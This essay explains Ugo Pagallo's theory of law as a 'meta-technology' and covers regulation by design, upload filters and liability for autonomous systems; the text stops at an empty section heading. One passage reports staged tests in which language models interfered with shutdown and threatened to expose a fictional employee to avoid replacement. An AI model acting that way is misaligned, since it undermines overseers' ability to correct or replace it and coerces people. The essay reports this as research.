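# Ugo Pagallo's theory of how law governs technology: meta-technology, spontaneous orders, design and secondary rules

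## Law as a technology that governs other technologies

Ugo Pagallo is an Italian legal philosopher and former lawyer who became professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turin. His work concerns the difficulty of writing laws for technologies whose behaviour and effects lawmakers cannot foresee. Robots are his main example. In *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), a conference paper on robots, ethics and law, he points out that two robots of the same model can come to behave differently, depending on their surroundings and on how people train and treat them. A legislator who has studied one may therefore know little about the other.

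Pagallo set out his answer at book length in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and applied it to the internet in *Good Onlife Governance* (2015). The second text came from the Onlife Initiative, a group of scholars that the European Commission brought together in 2012 under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. "Onlife" is Floridi's word for life in which online and offline can no longer be separated. Floridi recounts in *The Onlife Manifesto* that the group did its research that year and collected public responses in 2013. Pagallo wrote one of the eight short commentaries on the resulting manifesto. Later articles, including *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), discuss the legal status of AI systems.

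The central idea in these texts is that law is a "meta-technology", a means by which people set the conditions for designing, making and using other technologies. Pagallo develops it by combining ideas from four other thinkers.

### Kelsen, Hart, Hayek and Floridi

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who shaped much of twentieth-century continental legal thought, regarded law as a particular social technique, in which lawmakers get the conduct they want by penalizing its opposite. Each norm therefore has the form "if someone does A, an official ought to impose sanction B." Pagallo takes from Kelsen the picture of law as commands that a state backs with physical sanctions, and argues that this model copes badly with networked computers. Identity theft, phishing, viruses and spam all increased in the decade before he wrote, despite harsh national statutes such as the American anti-spam act of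 2003. Kelsen could have accepted all of this, because it shows that national sanctions have limited reach, not that legal norms lack the form he described.

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, thought that a theory of commands and sanctions left out much of how law works. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he separated primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are rules about rules. A speed limit is a primary rule, while the procedure a parliament uses to amend it and the test a court uses to decide whether a text counts as law are secondary rules. A society with only primary rules would have no deliberate way of changing them, which would be a serious problem if its technology changed every few years.

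Pagallo takes two Greek words for order from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A *taxis* is an order that someone plans, such as an army, a company or a statute. A *kosmos* is a spontaneous order, such as a language or a market, which grows out of many people's actions without anyone planning it. Hayek thought that much of law had grown this way, through custom and through judges settling disputes. He argued that a very complex order involves more particular facts than any one brain could gather, so nobody can build it piece by piece, and people can at most create conditions in which it forms. Pagallo accepts the distinction but rejects the pessimism that Hayek drew from it. He thinks that planners cannot replace a *kosmos*, but that their decisions can shape how it develops.

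The fourth idea is Floridi's "level of abstraction". Anyone who analyses a system first chooses which of its features to look at, and Floridi calls these features the observables. Together they work like an interface that lets some things through and hides the rest. In Floridi's example, a wine taster attends to colour and smell, while a buyer attends to vintage and price. The two can describe the same bottle without contradicting each other because they are working at different levels of abstraction. A level is good or bad for a purpose, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two descriptions is the true one.

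### What "meta-technology" means

*Law as Meta-technology* (2013), the last chapter of Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots*, starts from the hard cases that fill the rest of the book. A hard case is a legal question on which competent lawyers disagree about the terms, the reasoning or the principles that apply, such as whether a robot could ever be a legal person. Pagallo argues that these cases raise doubt about whether lawyers can always find the answer in existing legal sources, but do not show that law must fail in its aim of governing technological innovation. Some hard cases may have a single right answer that nobody has yet worked out, others leave several acceptable solutions open, and others may need a political decision in the form of an international agreement.

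To view law as a meta-technology is to view it in terms of its aim of governing other technologies. The observables are the conditions that legal rules place on those technologies: who may build a machine, what tests it must pass, where people may use it, and who pays when it does harm. Pagallo's abstract gives an example of how much these conditions can differ. When he wrote, the use of robot soldiers carried immunity, while the civil use of industrial and service robots carried responsibility without fault. An engineer might consider these machines closely related, but a lawyer at this level of abstraction sees two opposing sets of conditions and can ask whether anyone had a reason for the difference.

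Pagallo describes law as a meta-technology at one level of abstraction, without claiming that this is what law ultimately is. He can therefore also discuss law's moral principles without contradicting himself. This makes the concept hard to refute, so a fair critic has to ask instead whether it is useful.

Pagallo gives two reasons for distinguishing law as a technology that governs other technologies from Kelsen's idea of law as a social technique. The first comes from Hayek: planned law is only part of the legal order. A legislator who treats law purely as an instrument of control sees the planned order, which Hayek calls taxis, but overlooks the customs, commercial practices and professional habits through which much legal order comes about. The second reason is that technology changes law in return. Law has seldom stayed fixed while acting on its object, although an instrument of social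 control is supposed to.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has collected good historical evidence for this second point, though for his own purposes. His *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) describes how industrial machinery weakened some of the oldest assumptions of English and American law. Criminal courts had required proof of a guilty mind, but from the mid-nineteenth century they began to convict sellers of adulterated food and polluters of waterways without it, since prosecutors could hardly establish intent in every such case. Contract law had rested on what the parties actually agreed. By 1877, in a dispute over a railway company's terms, the English Court of Appeal asked whether the company had given its customer reasonable notice of them, rather than whether the customer knew of them and had agreed. Machinery thus changed what "crime" and "agreement" meant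 in court, including for people who had nothing to do with railways. In vitro fertilisation had a narrower effect. The first child conceived this way was born in 1978, and Parliament passed an act to license the technique in 1990.

### Why legal information resists compression

If law both governs technology and changes under its influence, lawmakers need a way to keep up. Pagallo doubts that they can do so by stating a few durable principles and letting the details follow, for a reason he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

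Chaitin measures the complexity of a piece of information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In symbols, for a string of digits x and a fixed computer U,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p. A million digits that simply alternate between 0 and 1 have a very small K, because a one-line program prints them all. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, since no program does much better than to list them. Most strings are of the second sort. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k digits, so fewer than one string in 2^k of length n can be shortened by more than k digits. With k at ten, that is less than one in a thousand. Chaitin applies the same measure to science, where a theory is a short program and the data are its output. To understand something is to compress it, and if the theory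 is as long as the data nobody has explained anything.

Pagallo applies this to law by arguing that in societies that depend on information technology, the quantity of information grows while its theoretical compression decreases. Every year there are more statutes, treaties, standards and codes of conduct, and fewer general principles from which a lawyer could derive them. Because he treats law as information, he also counts spontaneous orders as legal order, alongside planned law. Planned law is a set of instructions that determine how people and systems behave, while spontaneous orders consist of signals that people and machines exchange and adapt to without central control.

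Attempts to write law in a form that computers can process are an example of poor compression. In *The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation and its Governance*, Pagallo and Durante (2016) observe that programmers can define a few top-level concepts, such as obligation, prohibition and validity, quite well from the top down. Concepts one level below, such as "personal data", "security measures" and "data controller", depend so heavily on context that no short definition gives the right result across cases. Pagallo and Durante recommend that programmers build such systems from small pieces upward.

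The thesis conflicts with the view of Richard Epstein, the American legal scholar who argued for simpler law in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995). Epstein held that legal complexity is expensive, that it mainly benefits lawyers and officials, and that a handful of rules about self-ownership, first possession, contract, injury and compensation could handle most legal matters. On Pagallo's account of complexity, a code that short would have to lose information. Judges, contracts and technical standards would then supply the detail that the legislator left out, so the law as a whole would be no simpler.

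This is a decent reply to the hope that a short statute makes for simple law. It is weaker against Epstein's actual position, which Hayek's work supports, that simple rules can leave the complexity to a spontaneous order nobody needs to write down, as the rules of property and contract do for a market. The mathematics cannot settle the matter either, because K is uncomputable (no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary string) and statutes are far from random digits. Pagallo uses Chaitin's measure as an analogy, which supplies no figures, so whether legal information compresses less well than it did a century ago remains an empirical question.

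### Asbestos and electronic money

Pagallo's example of law governing a technology successfully is the dispute over asbestos at the World Trade Organization. In December 1996 France banned the manufacture, import and sale of asbestos, with narrow exceptions where no safer substitute existed. Canada, a leading exporter of white asbestos, brought a complaint in 1998. Trade law forbids a member state to treat imports less favourably than "like" domestic products, and Canada argued that the ban favoured French makers of substitute fibres. It also argued that careful handling would protect workers just as well as a ban would. In September 2000 a WTO panel agreed that asbestos and the substitute fibres were like products but allowed the ban under an exception for measures that protect human health. In March 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban and overturned the finding of likeness because the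 panel had not considered that asbestos causes cancer when it compared the products.

The case fits the idea of a meta-technology well. France set a condition on a material, and a second body of rules, on which national laws a trading state may keep, determined whether that condition could stand. The outcome was clear and held across borders. But asbestos is an easy test for a theory about unpredictable technologies. The fibres do not learn or adapt, and doctors had decades of evidence about them by 1996. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, had reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. The dispute shows that legal institutions can deal with a technology once its effects are thoroughly known, but it leaves open what they should do in the decades between the first warning and that point.

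His example of failure is the European Union's 2000 directive on electronic money. The directive covered prepaid value that a customer stores on an electronic device and spends with someone other than the issuer, and its drafters mainly had chip cards in mind. It was meant to open a market, but Mas-Guix (2008), in a legal working paper for the European Central Bank, found that years after it came into force the authorities had issued relatively few licences and the market was still modest. In October 2008 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive. Electronic Payments International reported that the Commission hoped for a market worth up to €10 billion by 2012. The replacement, Directive 2009/110/EC, followed in 2009. Riefa's later chapter on the new directive, a legal commentary, has a part on "the failure of the first Electronic Money Directive" and another on technology-neutral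 rules, which avoid tying a legal duty to one device.

Pagallo explains the failure by the arrival of other forms of online payment, especially PayPal, which soon forced the legislators in Brussels to amend their work. This explanation is a little too simple, because PayPal's service had been running in the United States since 1999 and the drafters overlooked it. It is also uncertain whether the directive caused the failure. TechnoLlama's *Virtual currencies stifled by regulation*, a post on a technology-law blog, agrees that the definitions were close to useless and that PayPal wrecked the scheme, but it blames the failure on the fact that debit cards already worked well and few people wanted another card. Mas-Guix cites limited consumer interest as well as the perceived failings of the rules. Those failings probably included the initial capital required of an issuer, which was €1 million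 under the first directive and is €350,000 under the second.

This untidiness supports Pagallo's more general point that law competes with other regulatory systems. Pagallo and Durante treat law and technology as competitors, and Pagallo adds market forces and social norms. Each steers conduct by its own means, and any of them can make another inadequate or superfluous. All four affected electronic money at once. Legislators defined a product, engineers offered a different one, banks already had a cheap alternative, and shoppers were used to it. A lawmaker who looked only at the text of the directive could not have predicted the result.

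The list resembles one in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), where the American law professor Lawrence Lessig described four forces that constrain a person: law, social norms, the market and architecture, meaning the built or programmed environment. For example, a statute can forbid smoking in some places, other people's disapproval discourages it, price limits it, and the strength of the cigarette affects how much anyone smokes. Lessig also saw that legislators can work through the other three forces by taxing tobacco, paying for campaigns or regulating nicotine. The idea that law sets conditions for other regulators therefore predates *The Laws of Robots* by fourteen years. Lessig's diagram puts the regulated person at the centre, whereas Pagallo takes the legislator's perspective and emphasises that the other three forces compete with law. They may defeat the legislator's plan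 and, over time, change the law itself.

### Does the concept earn its place?

As a causal theory, the idea of law as a meta-technology explains very little. Most of what happened to asbestos and electronic money can be described by saying that law regulates technology. The idea would not have helped anyone predict in 2000 that the French asbestos ban would survive and the e-money directive would not.

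The idea of law as a meta-technology works better as what Pagallo says it is, a choice of what to look at. "Law regulates technology" suggests a rule on one side and a device on the other, so the natural question is whether the rule is strict enough. That wording leaves room for questions about how people repair a rule when it fails, but it does not prompt them. Pagallo's version does, because it treats the rule as one human tool among others, each with side effects and a limited working life. On this view, the important fact about the regulation of electronic money is that nine years passed between the two directives. The focus on repair leads to Hart's secondary rules, and from there to Pagallo's later interest in special zones where officials relax some rules to test a technology.

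The concept of law as a meta-technology also contains a tension. "Meta" places law above other technologies, while Pagallo's account of competition places law beside them, as one of several regulatory systems, and allows that law may lose. The two are consistent only if "meta" describes what lawmakers are trying to do and competition describes how well they succeed. Pagallo's wording allows this reading, since he speaks of the *aim* of the law to govern innovation. On this reading, though, law's higher position is an ambition that someone has to defend.

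Brownsword gives the strongest reasons to think that it may not last. Machines have long exposed faults in legal rules, but Brownsword sees a second wave of disruption, in which regulators ask whether they need rules at all. Shortly before Christmas 2018, someone flew a drone near Gatwick airport, and the airport closed for two days. The British government responded with legal measures, promising new police powers and a three-mile no-fly zone. Others wanted a device that would make it impossible to fly a drone near a runway. Pilots ought to obey a legal rule but can still break it, and the device would remove that choice. Brownsword therefore treats legal rules as one kind of instrument in a larger "regulatory environment", and sorts the instruments by whether they are rules or technical measures and by whether a public or a private body imposes them.

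Pagallo answers that someone must decide whether to install the device, and legal rules can govern that decision, so law can set conditions on technical management as it does on other technologies. His joint article with Durante examines how law may govern the attempt to regulate people through design. The 2019 European copyright directive offers some support. As Brownsword describes it, the directive treats software that recognises protected content as central to the cooperation between copyright holders and internet companies. The legislature that called for this technical measure can also withdraw its call.

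The answer is weaker where no public body made the choice. Brownsword points out that private parties who design products and online services are also, in effect, regulators, whether or not a statute gives them that role. A company that makes an act impossible on its platform sets a condition on its users' conduct, and a court may never review that condition because nobody can break it. Law remains a meta-technology there only if legislators notice the design and have the power to change it. Brownsword wants them to work from a ranking of responsibilities, with the basic conditions of human social life at the top. Pagallo's concept contains no such ranking. It identifies law as the means of setting conditions, and he relies mainly on human rights and Floridi's information ethics to decide which conditions to set.

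## Spontaneous orders online and the limits of regulation by design

In *Good Onlife Governance*, Pagallo applies his picture of competing regulators to the internet. He starts from the premise that societies which once depended mainly on energy and raw materials now depend on information as a vital resource. A failure of security or connectivity therefore affects the whole infrastructure at once, across borders, and no national parliament can deal with it alone. His second premise is that unplanned orders, which Hayek called *kosmos*, keep emerging in such societies. Pagallo is thinking of file-sharing networks, which form faster than the local customs and transnational markets Hayek had in mind, and regardless of territory. He concludes that lawmakers must understand such an order before they intervene in it, but he holds, against Hayek, that planning can still shape how it develops.

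To explain the need for understanding, Pagallo borrows an image from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who compared the law to a gardener pruning an imperfect tree so that it grows properly. Pagallo adds that online the tree can strike back. His example is the defeat of two American anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Protect IP Act (PIPA), which would have let the authorities obtain court orders cutting foreign sites off from American search engines, payment companies and advertisers. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo with a black bar. Congressional leaders shelved both bills two days later, and neither became law.

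Pagallo calls this a response of the *kosmos*, which is partly right. Wikipedia's editors had debated the blackout and voted for it, and Google had lobbyists in Washington. A few well-connected organisations planned their actions, and millions of people then reacted spontaneously.

The phrase "good enough governance" comes from Merilee Grindle, a Harvard scholar of development policy. Aid agencies had been telling poor countries to reform almost every part of the state. Grindle called this agenda unrealistically long in *Good Enough Governance* (2004), and in *Good Enough Governance Revisited* (2005) she asked instead for the minimal conditions that allow political and economic development. China and Vietnam, for instance, had greatly reduced poverty while property rights remained insecure.

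The analogy with the internet is loose, because Grindle's fragile states lack money and trained officials, while the states that failed to stop spam had plenty of both. But her advice to ask what there is to build on before choosing a reform still applies. In a weak state that might be a working tax office, and online it is the order that users have already made. Pagallo doesn't provide the short list of priorities that Grindle's approach calls for, although his rule that self-enforcing technology should be a last resort would belong on it.

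Pagallo's case against Hayek rests on a distinction he shares with Floridi, between the players of a game and its designers. Players choose moves on a board that someone else made. A record company that sues a file sharer and a prosecutor who seeks a fine are both making moves. A government that orders every internet provider to install a filter is changing the board, which changes the moves available to everyone else. China did this with the filters and dead ends that keep its users on approved paths.

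### Small worlds and hubs

Advising lawmakers to understand a spontaneous order before interfering with it is useful only if there is something definite to understand. Pagallo proposes the shape of the network.

His first example is a regular network of 20 nodes in a circle, each linked to the two nearest nodes on either side. If the nodes are people, a message to the person opposite, ten places away, needs five steps, because each step covers at most two places. The network is also highly clustered. Its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's contacts who also know each other, is 0.5, because four contacts make six pairs and three of those pairs know each other. In a random network, where chance decides who knows whom, paths are short but clustering is low. With 20 people and four links each, the coefficient would be about 4/19, or 0.21, and in a large population it would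 be close to zero.

In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that a network can combine short paths with high clustering, which makes it a small-world network. They started from a regular network and rewired a few links at random. In Pagallo's drawing, three rewired links cut the distance to the person opposite from five steps to three, while most of the cliques remain. Rewiring shortens paths more in larger networks, because the longest path in the circle grows in proportion to the number of people, but in a random network it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

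Pagallo's second illustration, a circle of six billion people, is less reliable because its numbers are unsound, although the principle is sound. He gives eight degrees of separation if two links in 10,000 are random, and five if three are, without saying how many links each person has. With four links each, nobody could reach more than 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 people in five steps. Even with fifty links each, the limit is about 294 million.

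Everyone in the rewired circle still has roughly four links. Albert-László Barabási pointed out that most real networks grow, and that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs. In the pure form of this pattern, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−α), which is a power law. If α is 3, nodes with 20 links are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 2,000 links are one-eighth as common as nodes with 1,000. The ratio is the same at every size, so researchers call such networks scale-free. Pagallo holds that several spontaneous orders on the internet are both small worlds and scale-free.

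Pagallo quotes the economist Paul Ormerod on the different tactics a regulator would need for each network shape. In a random network, the regulator has to influence some critical proportion of the population, and spending too little to reach it is a waste. In a small world, it has to find the people with links across distant groups. In a scale-free network, it should focus on the hubs. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the usual explanation that hubs hold the network together, so it survives random failures but is vulnerable to deliberate attacks on the hubs. An order against a file-sharing network's main index should therefore disrupt it far more than warning letters to randomly chosen file sharers, which should do little. Mistakes at a hub also do more harm, because a filter there that wrongly blocks a lawful video blocks it for nearly everybody.

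Lawmakers have to judge what a network carries, not only its shape, before deciding whether to regulate it. Pagallo makes this point with a study of narcotics networks, which turned out to be small worlds with scale-free features, much like the early web.

### How much depends on scale-free networks

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the belief that scale-free networks are everywhere. They fitted power laws to 928 network data sets, checked whether each fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four alternative curves. Only 4% of the data sets met their strongest standard, and 49% showed no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure. In 88% of the data sets, a log-normal curve, which can also have a long tail, fitted at least as well. The evidence was weak at best for social networks but stronger for technological networks, about 28%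 of which met the "strong" standard. For several peer-to-peer networks, a power law was at least plausible.

The dispute has continued. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) applied methods from the physics of critical phenomena, which allow for the limited size of real networks, and found that many of them behave as the scale-free hypothesis predicts. The classification is also sensitive to details of the fitting procedure. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) refitted 3,440 sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. In about a tenth of them, the estimate switched between finite and infinite variance depending on how many nodes the procedure kept from those tied at the cut-off.

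Little of this weakens Pagallo's argument. A regulator looking for hubs needs to know that the distribution of links is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few nodes have far more links than the rest. Holme (2019) writes in *Rare and everywhere* that he believes most of his colleagues already considered this much more important than whether a power law fits. Some famous results do require a true power law, such as the theorem that epidemics on certain scale-free networks have no threshold below which they die out, but these results hold only for infinite networks, and Pagallo uses none of them. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) reports that hubs with up to 39 connections appeared among 626 AI agents without any social design. The network was too small to establish a power law, but anyone wanting to influence it could still have found the hubs.

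Broido and Clauset more seriously undermine a point Pagallo treats only briefly, where he comes close to taking hubs as the mark of a spontaneous order. They point out that a snapshot of a network cannot generally identify the process behind it, because many different processes can produce the same distribution of links. Airlines, for example, plan their hubs. Showing that a file-sharing network is a *kosmos* requires looking at its history, which is mixed: programmers designed the protocol, and users built the network through their use of it. Pagallo could accept this, since he assumes that online there is no *kosmos* without some *taxis*, or planned order. But while lawmakers can use his network theory to decide where to intervene, it leaves open how much of the network arose spontaneously.

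### Three aims of design

Pagallo sorts the ways in which lawmakers and engineers can regulate through design by what the designer is trying to achieve.

Some designs encourage people to change their behaviour. Most users of file-sharing networks download without contributing anything, which harms the network. Two popular programs, µTorrent and Vuze, slow down the downloads of anyone whose upload speed is too low. Other designers have tried reputation scores, or services in return for sharing. Pagallo most favours such designs when they add to the user's options.

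Other designs, which Pagallo calls digital airbags, reduce the harm that behaviour causes without trying to change the behaviour. For example, a hospital's information system can store patients' names separately from their diagnoses, so that someone who steals one file learns little. In his view, this interferes with nobody's autonomy, just as an airbag does not affect how people drive. But he sees a problem of responsibility if the airbag fails, so he wants engineers to compare the particular sequences of events that could lead to an accident and find their weak points, instead of relying on one overall probability.

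Self-enforcing technology makes the harmful act impossible. Examples include digital locks that stop people from copying films and music, internet filters, and the versions of privacy by design that protect personal data automatically, whatever the user would have chosen. Pagallo accepts that threats to national security or connectivity, child pornography, and cyber-terrorism may call for such measures, but only as an exception or a last resort.

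One reason is ethical. A design can settle a dispute about values before anyone has noticed it. For example, European data protection has traditionally required users to opt in, while the American approach lets them opt out, and a programmer has to build one or the other.

The legal reason is that automation can make a rule impossible to break. Pagallo and Durante observe that Kelsen's "ought" then gives way to an effect that follows from a technical instruction. A defendant therefore loses the chance to tell a judge that the rule is unjust or does not fit the case. Pagallo and Durante quote Lessig's warning that programmers, rather than courts, would then control access to content.

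Pagallo's technical objection is based on the same dependence on context that makes "personal data" hard to define for a computer. In 2015 he thought it impossible to write a program that prevents even defamation. This objection has weakened the most since then, because software now handles context far better. Still, defamation can depend on whether a statement is true, which may not be clear from the text alone. Pagallo and Durante grant that someone might build a smarter filter. Fewer errors would weaken the technical objection but strengthen the legal one, because nobody can disobey a filter that never fails. Pagallo would have done better to rely mainly on the legal objection.

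Pagallo draws one useful conclusion from the technical difficulties, that the burden of proof should be reversed for allegedly perfect self-enforcing technologies. He cites the US Supreme Court's 1997 decision on the Communications Decency Act, in which the court presumed, absent evidence to the contrary, that government regulation of speech is more likely to hinder the exchange of ideas than to help it.

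### Where the three aims run together

Pagallo is too generous when he says that digital airbags and encouragement, at least when it widens people's options, avoid the charge of paternalism. As he mentions, some internet providers count uploads against a monthly allowance. Their customers must either use up the allowance on uploads or put up with slow downloads, so for them the cap on download speed is a penalty. A default setting is gentler because anyone can change it, but most people never do, so whoever chooses the default in effect chooses for them.

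The hospital system is harder to classify. It protects the patient like an airbag, but it also acts as a lock by preventing the doctor from seeing the name and the diagnosis on one screen. Pagallo acknowledges that doctors may find the system onerous but still classes it as an airbag. In Floridi's terms, the patient's and the doctor's perspectives are two levels of abstraction, and the classification depends on whose conduct one observes.

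"Paternalism" is also the wrong word for much of what worries Pagallo, because it normally means interfering with people for their own good. A copyright filter interferes with users for the benefit of copyright holders, and a download cap does so for the benefit of other downloaders. His main objection seems to be that somebody has removed a choice without the authority of a public decision. That objection can apply to a default as easily as to a digital lock.

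Julia Black defined regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others. In *Design for the value of regulation*, Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who studies regulation by design, argues that this definition is too narrow, because technologies that mitigate harm can serve regulatory purposes without changing anyone's conduct. If she is right, airbags deserve closer scrutiny even if people behave as before, because someone decided which harms to reduce and should have to answer for that decision.

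Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who also contributed to *The Onlife Manifesto*, draws a better distinction between technology that merely enforces a rule and what she calls legal protection by design, where people have a democratic say in the technical rule and can contest it in court. A design with any of Pagallo's three aims may or may not be contestable. A hospital system passes this test if a doctor can override it and explain why afterwards, while an upload filter fails unless users whose uploads it blocks can get a decision from a person.

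Legal theorists disagree about how urgent this is. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, thinks familiar legal systems are moving from law towards technological management, and asks whether human agency can flourish there. Ződi and Bódig, in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law*, reply to Lucy, Hildebrandt and Brownsword that the practical problem is how to balance different ways of guiding behaviour, and that code is not about to replace law. European copyright enforcement provides evidence for both views.

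### Three strikes and upload filters

France's 2009 "three strikes" law, usually called HADOPI after its enforcement agency, provided for warning and then disconnecting internet subscribers whose connections were used for illegal copying. That June the Constitutional Council refused to let an administrative agency cut people off, and a second law gave the power to judges. In July 2013 the government abolished disconnection for this offence by decree but kept the fine. By then many users had moved from file sharing to streaming, which the agency did not monitor.

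Pagallo lists three-strikes schemes alongside digital locks and China's firewall, but the French scheme worked through letters, judges and penalties, and people could disobey it. It was an ordinary sanction with a technical punishment. The migration to streaming does look like a *kosmos*, or spontaneous order, reacting against regulation. But the Constitutional Council's intervention was the legal system correcting itself, which it could do because the scheme was a legal rule.

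In the *Netlog* case, which Pagallo and Durante examine in detail, the Belgian rights society SABAM asked a court to make a social network install a filter covering all its users, at the network's own expense and for an unlimited period. In February 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled that European law precluded such an order. The system would have seriously burdened the company's freedom to do business, and it might have blocked lawful communications because it could not adequately tell them from unlawful ones.

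Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive then made content-sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads unless they took steps to keep out works that copyright holders had identified. Critics expected this to make filters mandatory on most platforms, as EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, recalls in *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* (2022). Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the provision.

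The court dismissed Poland's action, although it agreed with the critics about the effect of Article 17. In its press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), it accepted that platforms must in practice review uploads in advance, that many need automatic tools to do so, and that this limits freedom of expression. It found the limitation justified by the directive's safeguards. The directive excludes measures that block lawful uploads, lets users post parody and pastiche, and requires copyright holders to supply the relevant information first. It also rules out a general duty to monitor and gives users a way to challenge wrongful blocking. The court also repeated the principle from *Netlog* that a filter which cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression.

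One of these safeguards resembles a proposal by Pagallo and Durante. They take from Hart the idea of a plain case, in which everyone agrees how the general terms of a rule apply, and argue that machines may decide such cases while people decide the hard ones. The court similarly held that platforms need not block material if they would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful. But Pagallo and Durante insist that people must also sort the plain cases from the hard ones. A filter does this sorting itself when it finds twenty seconds of a film in someone's video and either blocks the video as copying or lets it through as possible parody. A person might not review the decision until the user complains, by which time a topical joke may be worthless.

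Pagallo and Durante also argue that a community can tolerate more risk from automation when it agrees on the values at stake. Europe had no such agreement about upload filters. Verfassungsblog's *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022) describes a controversial legislative process with heavy lobbying from all sides. By this criterion, copyright was poorly suited to automatic enforcement.

According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the court noted that no valid alternative to automatic recognition and filtering tools currently appeared to exist, so the judgment meets Pagallo's last-resort rule in a narrow sense. But the harms that Pagallo thought might justify prevention were as serious as cyber-terrorism and child pornography, and unauthorised copies of songs are not. The court required a fair balance between copyright and free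 expression, which is a much less demanding standard than Pagallo's.

It also took the platforms' duty as given and considered which tools could fulfil it. Under that approach, a filter counts as the last resort for almost any sufficiently demanding duty, because no other tool can check millions of uploads. Pagallo's rule constrains legislators only if they apply it earlier, when they choose the duty. They could then still have considered a levy on platforms to pay copyright holders, which would not have required anyone to block uploads.

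## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm

When an upload filter wrongly blocks a video, the platform that runs the filter is an obvious defendant. It is harder to decide who is responsible when a machine learns from its surroundings and does something that neither its maker nor its owner chose. Pagallo addressed this problem in *From Automation to Autonomous Systems* (2017), an invited paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

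Pagallo begins with the vending machine, which German jurists wrote about in a series of works between 1892 and 1899. In private law, they discussed what role the parties' will could play in a contract carried out by a mechanism. In criminal law, they asked whether automation had opened loopholes. A judge can extend a rule of contract by analogy, but cannot punish anyone without an explicit criminal statute, so only legislators can close a criminal loophole, which can take a long time. Fraud in German law meant deceiving a person, so it did not readily cover cheating a machine out of a service, and legislators added a separate offence only in 1935.

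Pagallo sees the debate continuing in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". He asked whether a company could avoid the rule by attributing a result to an employee who had never examined it. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

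The owner of a vending machine in the 1890s knew in advance everything it was built to do. For Pagallo, the main change since then is that machine-learning systems can define or modify the rules by which they decide.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Pagallo blames much of the confusion about such systems on the word "autonomy", which has three meanings. In the most basic one, which he takes from Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, a system is autonomous if it can change its internal state without an outside stimulus, as an alarm clock can. Pagallo therefore calls a system an agent rather than a tool only if it also responds to its surroundings and can improve the rules by which its state changes. A thermostat responds to its surroundings but never improves its rules, while a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections does both.

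Engineers and officials usually treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The US Department of Transportation's 2016 policy on automated vehicles distinguished six levels, from 0, where a human driver does everything, to 5, where the system can drive in any conditions a person could. The most controversial meaning likens a machine's autonomy to a human's, sometimes including free will and moral agency. Pagallo attributes this meaning to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That attribution seems unfair, because the campaign objects to weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and a weapon can do that without free will.

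He also puts too much into the human-like category. In 2017 he classed AI systems that develop an interest in self-preservation, or that harm people to benefit themselves, as science-fiction scenarios that lawyers should set aside for more pressing cases. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have seen language models behave in such ways in staged tests. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, and some threatened to reveal a fictional employee's secret to avoid being replaced. The researchers designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use, or whether a model wants anything.

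A court would not need to establish the model's intentions, though, because a system can resist shutdown without free will if it pursues a goal and can affect whether it stays switched on. The tests also matter for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. A developer who gives such a model control of important equipment can no longer easily claim that this behaviour was unforeseeable.

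### Twenty-seven cases

In *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo sorts the possible cases into a grid. A robot may count as a legal person with rights and duties, as an agent that creates rights and obligations (usually for somebody else), or as a source of damage for which other people answer. The law may then grant immunity, impose liability without fault (strict liability), or require compensation because someone was at fault (which Pagallo calls "unjust damages"). Each of these nine combinations can arise in criminal law, contract, or tort (the law of wrongs outside any contract), which makes 27 cases. If a household robot scalds a guest and its owner must pay however careful they were, the case falls under source of damage, strict liability and tort.

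Pagallo narrows the 27 cases to eight problematic ones by considering how far lawyers agree about them. In some cases the technology doesn't affect existing legal principles. In others it makes them harder to apply, but lawyers can still reach a clear answer by analogy, for example by treating a robot's keeper like the keeper of a dangerous animal. The eight problematic cases are hard cases about immunity for the use of robot soldiers, personal accountability for what robo-traders do, and both strict and fault-based liability for service robots.

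The number eight therefore reflects the state of legal opinion around 2013. It should change as courts settle open cases and new machines raise doubts about settled ones. The grid also treats "robot" as a single category, although Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, warns that the word covers very different applications, some of which factories have long used. Pagallo later made a similar point about the "robotax" proposed in 2017, since it was far from clear which machines the tax should cover.

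### A fraud that nobody intended

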